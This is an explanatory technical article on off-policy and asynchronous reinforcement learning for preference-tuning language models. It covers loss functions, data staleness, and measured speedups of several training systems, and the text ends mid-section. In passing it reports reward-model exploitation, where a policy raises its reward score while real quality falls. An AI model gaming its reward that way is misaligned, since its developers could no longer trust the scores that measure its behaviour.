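# Off-policy and asynchronous reinforcement learning for training language models from preference feedback

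## How language models are trained from preferences, and where old data comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to people's preferences. The model writes responses to prompts, people or a second model judge those responses, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. In the simplest setup, the computers generate a batch of responses, score it, update the model and only then generate again, so part of the hardware sits idle while the rest works. To avoid this idle time, engineers run generation and updating at the same time, and the model then learns from responses that a slightly older version of itself wrote. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "online but off-policy" in *Asynchronous RLHF*.

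A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response $y$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a probability distribution over actions. In this field, the policy is the language model being trained, and an action is a whole response.

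### The usual sequence

Most later work is a variation on the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for each written answer. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the model to score higher. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT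 model to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

The middle step uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

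This recipe used old data from the start. Ouyang and colleagues note that the reward-model and reinforcement-learning steps can be repeated, with new comparisons of the current best model's outputs each time. In practice, most of their comparisons used text from the supervised models, and only some used text from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

Training recipes have since grown. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes Tülu 3, an open recipe that uses about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The same algorithms can optimize verifiable rewards or rewards learned from preferences, and much of the recent research on old data uses mathematics problems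 because they are easy to score exactly. These results need separate confirmation for preference feedback, where the score comes from a learned model that can be wrong.

### From preference pairs to an objective

A label says which response is better and nothing about by how much. The usual way to get a numerical score out of many such labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

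$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 means little until one knows what the alternatives scored. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training minimizes

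$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. Lambert reports that most practitioners make a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

The model assumes that the labels reflect one consistent ranking. Zeng and colleagues show how a group of people can violate this assumption even if each person is consistent. With three labelers and three responses, two labelers may prefer the first response to the second, two the second to the third, and two the third to the first, so no set of scores can match all three majority preferences.

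Given a reward model, the reinforcement learning step pursues

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the supervised model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, which matters because optimizing too far against an imperfect reward model raises the reward score while the real quality of the responses falls.

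This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The solution multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which has far too many terms to compute, so training has to approach the solution through samples.

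### The losses

The basic policy gradient, REINFORCE, samples a response from the current policy and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REINFORCE}}=-\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The update makes responses that scored above the baseline $b$ more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The difference $r-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected for its prompt. The baseline reduces noise without shifting the average update, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses is zero. This average need not be zero when another policy supplies the responses, and the derivation of the gradient also assumes that responses come from the current policy.

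REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLOO}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so no separate model has to predict the typical reward. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first response gets an advantage of 1 and the others get $-1/3$.

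Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, allows several updates on one batch. It compares the current probability of each token with the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

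PPO raises or lowers a token's probability according to the token's advantage, and stops once the probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. The advantages come from a value function, another model that estimates the expected reward at each token and needs its own memory.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function and takes its advantages from a group of $G$ responses to one prompt:

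$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],\quad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

GRPO is a form of PPO in which a response gains probability if it scored above its group's average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses scored alike. Lambert shows that without this division, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. Implementations of REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO includes it as a separate term in the loss.

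Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new responses. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward. A response's reward then has two parts: $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

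$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

DPO widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the starting model. It constrains only the responses in the dataset, and Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example of how this can fail. The starting model splits its probability evenly between two responses and gives a third none, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that optimizes the KL-penalized objective gives the third response no probability. DPO's loss, however, reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, even if most of the probability has moved to the third, which does not appear in the data.

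Online DPO keeps the formula and changes the source of the pairs. At each step the current policy writes two responses, the reward model ranks them as $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the update minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{online DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),\qquad y^+,y^-\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

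The comparison now uses text that the model tends to write. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods halfway between offline preference optimization and on-policy reinforcement learning.

### Online is not the same as on-policy

Training is online if it generates new responses as it goes, and offline if it uses only a dataset fixed beforehand. It is on-policy if the current version of the model wrote the response it is learning from, and off-policy if any other version or source did. All four combinations of these occur. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also defines on-policy and off-policy by the relation between the policy that generates the data and the policy being improved, regardless of when the data was generated.

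| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Online** | PPO generates one batch, makes a single update on it and discards it | The model trains on responses it wrote one update ago while the next batch is in production |
| **Offline** | DPO makes its first update on pairs that the starting model wrote | DPO trains on a published dataset of other models' responses |

Offline data generated by the model being trained are on-policy only until the first update, after which they come from an earlier version of the model. Starting with such data can still help. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that offline training improved when the fixed dataset was close to what the starting policy would write, and they compare this to the initial stage of an online run. In practice, the term "on-policy" is used more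 loosely. Lambert describes preference datasets that count as "on-policy" because some of the responses come from the model in training, mixed with responses from many other models.

Tang and colleagues also compared online and offline training, using the same contrastive loss, a relative of DPO, and changing only the source of the responses. The offline version trained directly on a set of preference pairs, while the online version learned from a preference model fitted to the same pairs. They evaluated both with a stronger preference model in place of human judges. Across four public datasets, the online version generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its peak performance was higher on all four.

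Online training on fresh responses can do worse than offline training if the reward model scores those responses poorly. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on multilingual preference tuning with self-generated responses, scored responses with Skywork, an external reward model. Offline DPO reached about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding features that the reward model overrates. An offline run uses the reward model only once, to build the dataset, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit it.

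### The importance ratio

Suppose an older version of the model wrote the responses at hand. Call it the behavior policy $\mu$, and call the version now under update the learner policy $\pi_\theta$. The importance ratio is the learner's probability of a response divided by the behavior policy's, $w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. Multiplying by it turns an average over old responses into an average over new ones, for any quantity $f$:

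$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)f(y)\big]&=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\\&=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big]\end{aligned}$$

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses: a curt one with reward 0 and a polite one with reward 1. The old policy wrote the polite one 20% of the time, and the current policy writes it 50% of the time. The average reward over old responses is 0.2, but the current policy's expected reward is 0.5. Weighting the polite response's reward by its importance ratio, $0.5/0.2=2.5$, corrects the average to $0.2\times2.5=0.5$.

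The identity requires that the old policy could have produced every response the new one might. It holds for averages over unlimited samples, but in a finite batch a few very large ratios can outweigh all the others. Applying the identity to the policy gradient gives the loss in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which is the average of $-w(x,y)A(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the behavior policy's responses. PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token instead of multiplying the ratios together over the whole response.

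DPO's formula also contains ratios, but their denominator is always the response's probability under the reference policy, even if another model wrote the response. These ratios measure how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. Unlike importance-sampling ratios, they don't correct for the age or origin of the data.

### How responses become off-policy

The oldest source of off-policy data is the practice of making several updates on one batch. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the common practice of generating a large batch and splitting it into mini-batches, with one update for each. If 8,192 responses are split into eight mini-batches, the first is on-policy, but the model has been updated seven times before the trainer reaches the last. The staleness of the data is the number of updates between the behavior policy and the learner policy,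 which ranges from zero to seven in this example. Training on the same responses repeatedly has a similar effect. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common.

Asynchronous training adds staleness as a side effect. Generation and updating run on separate hardware, and the generators use a copy of the weights that is refreshed at intervals. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that the trainer keeps updating the weights both while a response is being written and while the finished response waits to be used. In the simplest version, which Noukhovitch and colleagues used for preference training, every response is exactly one update old.

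A third source of old data is deliberate storage in a replay buffer, which holds earlier responses and their scores so that training can reuse them. This reduces the need to generate new responses but makes the training data much staler. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* treats which responses to replay and when to replay them as separate decisions.

Responses may also come from a different model. Preference datasets such as UltraFeedback collect responses from many models and use a strong model to choose the preferred ones. Lambert reports that for the open model Olmo 3, the preferred responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that, on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, models about to be trained gave their own responses a higher probability than the dataset's in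 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Such datasets also often lack the probability that the original model gave to each response, which is needed to compute an importance ratio.

The last source exists even when the weights are identical. Generation software and training software implement the same model with different low-level code, batching and numerical precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) stresses that this gap remains at zero staleness and, though small for each token, accumulates over a long response. Making the two programs' results bitwise identical would close the gap, but *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that it would not affect the staleness from repeated updates and asynchronous generation.

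*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) cites evidence that PPO's clipping, which works against staleness, fails against numerical mismatch. An asynchronous system has both problems at once. The paper's own experiments use mainly mathematics datasets, so they do not establish how much the mismatch matters when the score comes from a reward model trained on preferences.

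Learning from slightly outdated copies of a policy predates language-model training. In 2016 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of a game-playing program ran in parallel and updated shared weights without waiting for one another. In 2018 Lasse Espeholt and colleagues published IMPALA, which split the work between "actors" that played and a central "learner" that updated the weights. It used capped importance ratios to correct for the actors' lag. This work inspired the asynchronous RLHF system of Noukhovitch and colleagues. To their knowledge, all earlier published RLHF systems were synchronous.

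## Running generation, scoring and training at the same time

In an asynchronous system, generators write responses, which pass through a scoring service and a queue to the learner. The learner uses them to update the weights. A controller controls when new responses are started and when the updated weights are copied back to the generators.

### The path of a response

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe this cycle for a system built at Tsinghua University and Ant Group. The controller sends a prompt from the dataset to a generator, then passes the generator's response to the reward service. For a programming task, this service extracts the code and runs unit tests; in preference training, a reward model or an AI judge would score the response instead. The response and its score go into a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the learner trains on it and saves the new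 weights, and the controller has the generators load them. The generators keep writing while the learner trains, and the learner waits only when the buffer runs low. AReaL discards each response after using it in one training batch, whereas the replay systems keep old responses for reuse.

The text and the score are not enough to train on. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a training system from Baidu, lists what its generators record for every token:

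- the token itself, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence from the one the model wrote
- the log-probability the generator gave it, which supplies the denominator of the importance ratio
- the version number of the weights that produced it, from which the learner can work out its staleness
- a mask that separates the model's own tokens from text returned by a tool, which the model should not learn to imitate

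The reward is assigned to the last token. Algorithms such as RLOO, GRPO and online DPO also need a record of which responses belong to the same prompt.

Copying the weights back can take longer than the rest of the step. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes Meta's system for training models of up to 405 billion parameters, cites a copying time of 111 s for a 70-billion-parameter model in OpenRLHF, an earlier open system. It extrapolates to more than 900 s for a 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's system sends each piece of the weights directly from a training GPU's memory to a generating GPU's, which takes about 2 s. If copying is slow, engineers have to synchronize the weights less often, so the generators work with older weights.

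### A timing example

A step might need 60 s of generation and 10 s of scoring on one pool of GPUs, then 40 s of training on another. Run in sequence, these stages take 110 s, and the training pool is idle for 70 s. If the learner instead trains on the previous batch while the other pool generates and scores the next one, the step takes 70 s, the time the slower pool needs, and the training pool is idle for 30 s. Moving some of the training GPUs to generation would shorten the step further, and so would scoring each response as soon as it is finished.

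Suppose one response takes 180 s to generate and the others take at most 60 s. If the stages run in sequence, the step grows to 230 s. With a lag of one batch, it grows to 190 s, because the next batch is not complete until the slow response arrives. Handling responses individually avoids this wait. Generators that have finished take new prompts, the learner fills its batch with whatever responses have arrived, and the slow response joins a later batch. Here, it joins the batch that starts training at 210 s, after the learner has made two updates.

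| Arrangement | Ordinary step | Step with one 180 s response | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in sequence | 110 s | 230 s | 0 |
| Gradients computed as responses arrive, one update at the end | about 70 s | about 190 s | 0 |
| Learner one batch behind | 70 s | 190 s | 1 |
| Responses handled individually | about 70 s | about 70 s | 1 for most, 2 for the slow one |

Such slow responses are common. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, code and tasks scored by an AI judge. Three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Generation took 66% to 72% of each step, scoring 5% to 13% and training 21% to 23%. Slides on *AReaL* give an example in which one two-hour response holds up a batch of ten-minute ones.

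However, comparing 110 s with 70 s overstates the advantage of asynchronous training, because a synchronous system can use all its GPUs to generate and then all of them to train, instead of leaving half idle. With two equal pools and perfect scaling, the synchronous step would take 55 s, less than the 70 s of the overlapped step. But generation scales much worse than that. Memory read speed limits how fast a GPU can produce tokens, so extra GPUs let the system generate more responses at once but do little to reduce the time the longest response takes.

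Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a paper on Alibaba's system ROLL Flash, make this argument precise. Let $N$ be the number of responses per step, $K$ the number of workers, $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ the average generation and training time per response, $L$ the longest generation time, and $\alpha$ the number of updates by which generation may lag. If the system trains on each response once, the time per step satisfies

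$$T_{\text{sync}}\le\frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{train}})+L,\qquad T_{\text{async}}\le\frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{train}})+\frac{L}{\alpha+1}$$

The synchronous system may have to wait for a slow response in every batch, while the asynchronous one spreads that wait over $\alpha+1$ batches. The asynchronous bound assumes that the system splits its workers so that both pools take equally long. The two bounds differ only in the term for the longest response. With 60 s of ordinary generation, 40 s of training and a longest response of 180 s, the bound is 280 s for synchronous training, 190 s with a lag of one and 145 s with a lag of three. It stays above 100 s however large the lag. These are upper limits, not predictions, but they fit the paper's experimental finding that a small lag is often enough for nearly the full speedup.

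### How far generators may run ahead

Without a limit, fast generators would fill the queue with ever older responses. The simplest limit is the one-batch lag from the example. AReaL has an adjustable limit $\eta$ instead. If $B$ is the batch size, $i$ the current version of the learner policy and $N_r$ the number of responses requested so far, including the new one, the controller starts a new response only if

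$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

If the batch size is 100, the learner is at version 5 and $\eta=2$, the controller may start response 800 but must hold back response 801 until the next update. Setting $\eta=0$ makes the system synchronous. Fu and colleagues recommend a large $\eta$ for speed, because a few very long responses can hold up the generators when $\eta$ is small.

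A response that takes unusually long to write keeps aging, so a cap on outstanding work does not by itself limit the age of each response. ROLL Flash therefore applies its age limit to each one separately, counting from the model version that began it.

*LoongSage* compares three ways of enforcing a limit on staleness. The loosest restricts only the total number of unfinished and waiting prompts. Short responses then finish first and fill the batches, which biases training toward them. Under a stricter rule, the system doesn't start a prompt that is too far ahead of the oldest unfinished one. This keeps staleness near the limit, but one slow response can stall the whole system. Under the third rule, the system starts prompts freely but trains on finished ones only if they are within one batch of the oldest outstanding prompt.

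LoongSage's developers timed the first and third rules on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. With the limit set to one step, the third rule took 435 s per step and the first, which is the loosest, took 455 s, so keeping the data in rough order did not slow training. Raising the limit to two steps saved only another 6 s.

When generators are far from the learner, the time needed to send them new weights limits how fresh their responses can be. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 64 GB and takes more than eight minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-2, on mathematics and programming tasks with verifiable rewards. Independent contributors in different parts of the world ran the generators that produced its responses. Such generators keep writing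 with old weights while the new ones download. Fu and colleagues count INTELLECT-2 among the systems that keep the lag to one or two versions, so distance does not force the data to be very old if generating a batch takes longer than sending the weights. The learner must also be able to check that outside contributors used the right model.

### Responses that outlast an update

A long response may be unfinished when new weights arrive. AReaL pauses generation, loads the new weights and continues from the same token. A generator normally stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in a KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. These results depend on the weights, so AReaL discards them and recomputes them with the new weights. PipelineRL, a 2025 system from ServiceNow, also changes the weights in the middle of a response.

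When the generator switches to a new version of the policy partway through a response, the beginning and end of that response come from different behavior policies. Fu and colleagues prove that the response is still equivalent to a sample from a single policy that switches versions at the same tokens. The learner can therefore compute a valid importance ratio for each token, provided the generator recorded the probabilities. The opening tokens are still as stale as they would have been without the switch.

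LlamaRL generates long responses in pieces, storing an unfinished response at the end of one iteration and resuming it in a later one, so no batch has to wait for it. This technique does not require separate hardware pools. In *LoongSage*'s test on 16 GPUs, a system that alternated between generation and training took 581 s per step. Carrying over partial responses reduced this to 490 s, and the fastest fully asynchronous version took 429 s. Carrying over responses therefore gave more than half of the time saving without running the two stages at once, although these responses still contain tokens generated by different versions of the weights.

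In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to generating one response with several versions of the weights, because recomputing the cache takes a lot of computation for long responses and because mixing policies departs from the standard formulation of the algorithm. Their system, built at the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions loaded on different generators and finishes each response with the version that began it. It retains at most $K$ versions and drops the oldest only after collecting all of that version's responses. As the work for an old version runs out, the system reassigns its GPUs to newer versions and moves the remaining responses to other machines. The KV cache can move with them because it remains valid wherever the same weights are loaded.

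When Hu and colleagues switched off this reassignment for a 560-billion-parameter model, generation took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous system. Moving the cache has a smaller effect. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut average generation time from 183 s to 166 s.

In a comparison of training rewards for the 32-billion-parameter model over 100 steps, DORA closely followed the synchronous baseline, while training with partial responses and training with a one-step lag both ended lower. Mixing model versions within a response may explain the lower reward with partial responses, but not with the one-step lag. Staleness doesn't explain the one-step result either, because that data was at most one update old and DORA allowed a lag of three. The comparison is therefore better evidence that DORA works as a system than for any particular explanation of why the alternatives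 did worse. DORA's throughput was only 1.11 to 1.17 times that of training with partial responses.

### Age gained while writing and while waiting

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* gives a formula for how much of a response's staleness comes from writing and how much from waiting. Suppose version $v_t$ of the model wrote token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, the learner had reached version $c$ when the response was complete, and it trains on the response at version $j$. The average staleness of the tokens is then

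$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{while writing}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

If version 10 of the model wrote the first half of a response, version 12 wrote the second half, and the response then went unused until version 15, its average staleness is four, with one from writing and three from waiting. The waiting is avoidable, since when generators outpace the learner, a longer queue makes every response older without making the learner any faster.

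The paper's method, PACE, discards surplus responses. If 150 responses are waiting and the target is 100, the instantaneous rejection rate is one third, which PACE smooths over time. To choose which responses to reject, it counts waiting time in full but discounts age gained during generation if the model's probabilities for the text have barely changed. It checks this by recomputing the probabilities of tokens generated before a weight update and comparing them with the recorded ones. Rejecting by age alone would disproportionately remove long responses, which tend to come from harder problems.

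The main test trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with automatically checked answers. The table gives the best average accuracy on six benchmarks within 300 steps.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% |
| Asynchronous, no rejection | 36.34% |
| Asynchronous, rejecting by total age | 39.20% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.29% |
| PACE, ignoring waiting time when choosing what to reject | 36.15% |

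The last row did no better than asynchronous training without rejection, so it matters which responses the system discards as well as how many.

Time per step can overstate the gain. On six GPUs, a synchronous step took 97 s, an unfiltered asynchronous step 26 s and a PACE step 28 s, a speedup of about 3.4 for PACE. But PACE reached the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, a speedup of about 1.9. None of this has been shown for preference feedback, where discarding responses also wastes any scores an expensive AI judge has already given them.

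### Recovering the time without old data

The second row of the timing table shows that a system can overlap generation and training without any staleness. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, built such a system at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. At the start of each step, all generators receive the current weights. The learner computes a gradient for each response as it arrives and adds it to a running total, but updates the weights only after the last one. Every response comes from the current policy, and the update is the same as in synchronous training because the order of addition does not affect a sum. The step takes about as long as the slower of the two stages, so overlap can at most double the speed. The method avoids staleness only if the learner makes one update per batch, rather than one per mini-batch.

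Overlapping the stages increased throughput for Qwen3-8B on 16 Huawei Ascend processors to 1.92 times that of the same system run synchronously. For a 32-billion-parameter model, throughput rose less, to 1.66 times with an 8,000-token context and 1.28 times with a 16,000-token context. Both tests used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

Lu and Luo also compared their system with AReaL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and elementary mathematics problems. Their system was 1.41 times as fast and reached 77.6% accuracy, against 68.1% for AReaL with a staleness limit of one. They suggest that off-policy data may have caused the accuracy gap, but the comparison does not isolate this cause because the two systems also divided their GPUs differently between training and generation.

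Periodic Asynchrony still has to wait for the longest response in each batch. RollPacker groups the long responses together instead. Most of its steps are short rounds, in which it starts more responses than it needs and keeps the first to finish. To get 128 prompts with eight responses each, it starts about 160 prompts with ten responses each. The remaining prompts go into a queue, and once the queue holds 128, RollPacker runs a long round that lets every response finish. It also scores responses while others are still being generated, and starts computing gradients on GPUs that have run out of generation work.

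Among responses to the same prompt, this favors the shorter ones, because they finish first. Gao and colleagues argue that it only changes the order of the data, but that is true only of the prompts. Hu and colleagues object that such selection distorts the advantages in group-based methods like GRPO. The responses come from the current weights but are no longer a random sample of what the model would write. This can't be detected from an importance ratio, because the behavior and learner policies are identical. In the experiments, validation scores stayed close to those of synchronous training at all three model sizes. The effect could be larger in preference training if the reward model's scores depend on length.

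### Measured speedups

The published figures are hard to compare, because each system chose its own baseline and some report only part of the step.

| System | Model and hardware | Task and source of reward | Speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL, Fu and colleagues | Up to 32B parameters | Mathematics and code, automatic checks | Up to 2.77× | Synchronous systems with as many GPUs |
| *LlamaRL* | 405B parameters, H100 GPUs | Mainly rule-based scoring | Up to 10.7× | System similar to DeepSpeed-Chat |
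| PipelineRL | 128 H100 GPUs | Long-form reasoning, verifiable rewards | About 2× faster learning | Conventional reinforcement learning |
| ROLL Flash, Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 128 GPUs | Verifiable rewards | 2.12× | Synchronous version |
| DORA, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, 128 H800 GPUs | Open-source benchmarks | 2.12× | Synchronous version |
| *LoongSage* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 H20 GPUs | Mathematics, automatic checks | 1.35× | Generation and training alternating on the same GPUs |
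| Periodic Asynchrony, Lu and Luo | Qwen3-8B, 16 Ascend processors | Mathematics, automatic checks | 1.92× | Synchronous version |
| RollPacker, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with 7B to 32B parameters, 16 to 64 H800 GPUs | Mathematics, code and questions scored by an AI judge | 2.03× to 2.56× | veRL, a synchronous system |

Asynchrony accounts for only part of LlamaRL's unusually high figure. The system also runs generation on separate GPUs, can use lower numerical precision for it, and copies weights much faster than earlier systems. Most of the other results lie between 1.3× and 2.8×, and the two on-policy systems fall well within that range. ROLL Flash also achieved 2.72× on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, where collecting data involves waiting for the environment as well as generating text.

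DORA has been used at the largest scale, with Meituan running it on 4,096 accelerators to train its released model LongCat-Flash-Thinking. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as in Meituan's synchronous system on mathematics and tool use, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks. These figures cover only generation. If generation takes 70% of a sequential step and becomes 6.2 times as fast while the other stages take the same time, the whole step becomes about 2.4 times as fast.

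None of the papers on these systems reports a speedup with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured that case on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Among the larger systems, RollPacker comes closest, since an AI judge scores part of its data. In RollPacker's measurements, tasks with a judge had the same long tail of responses as mathematics and code, and scoring took 7% of the step time, so these tasks also have the idle time that asynchronous systems recover.

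The gain from overlapping these stages in preference training would depend on response length. Fu and colleagues describe earlier asynchronous RLHF work as limited to short contexts, where there is less waiting to eliminate. RollPacker's results suggest that faster scoring matters more when responses are shorter. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, grouping the long ones made training 1.30 times as fast, and improvements to scoring raised the speedup to 2.01 times. With responses of up to 32,000 tokens, grouping alone made training 2.21 times as fast, and better scoring raised the speedup only to 2.48 times.

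## What happens to preference training as its data gets older

Running generation and training at the same time helps only if the model still learns well from older responses. Two controlled studies measured this with reward models trained on preferences. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the age of the data and compared several losses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) focused on DPO and varied how often the generator received new weights.

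### Making the data old on purpose

Noukhovitch and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries, along with pairs of summaries in which human raters marked the better one. People cannot score every summary a model writes during an experiment, so the team relabeled the pairs with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model and treated its labels as the truth. They fine-tuned models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, on the human-written summaries, and trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels. Only the smaller model supplied rewards during reinforcement learning. The team evaluated the results with the gold model, so a policy that had merely learned to exploit the smaller model would score badly.

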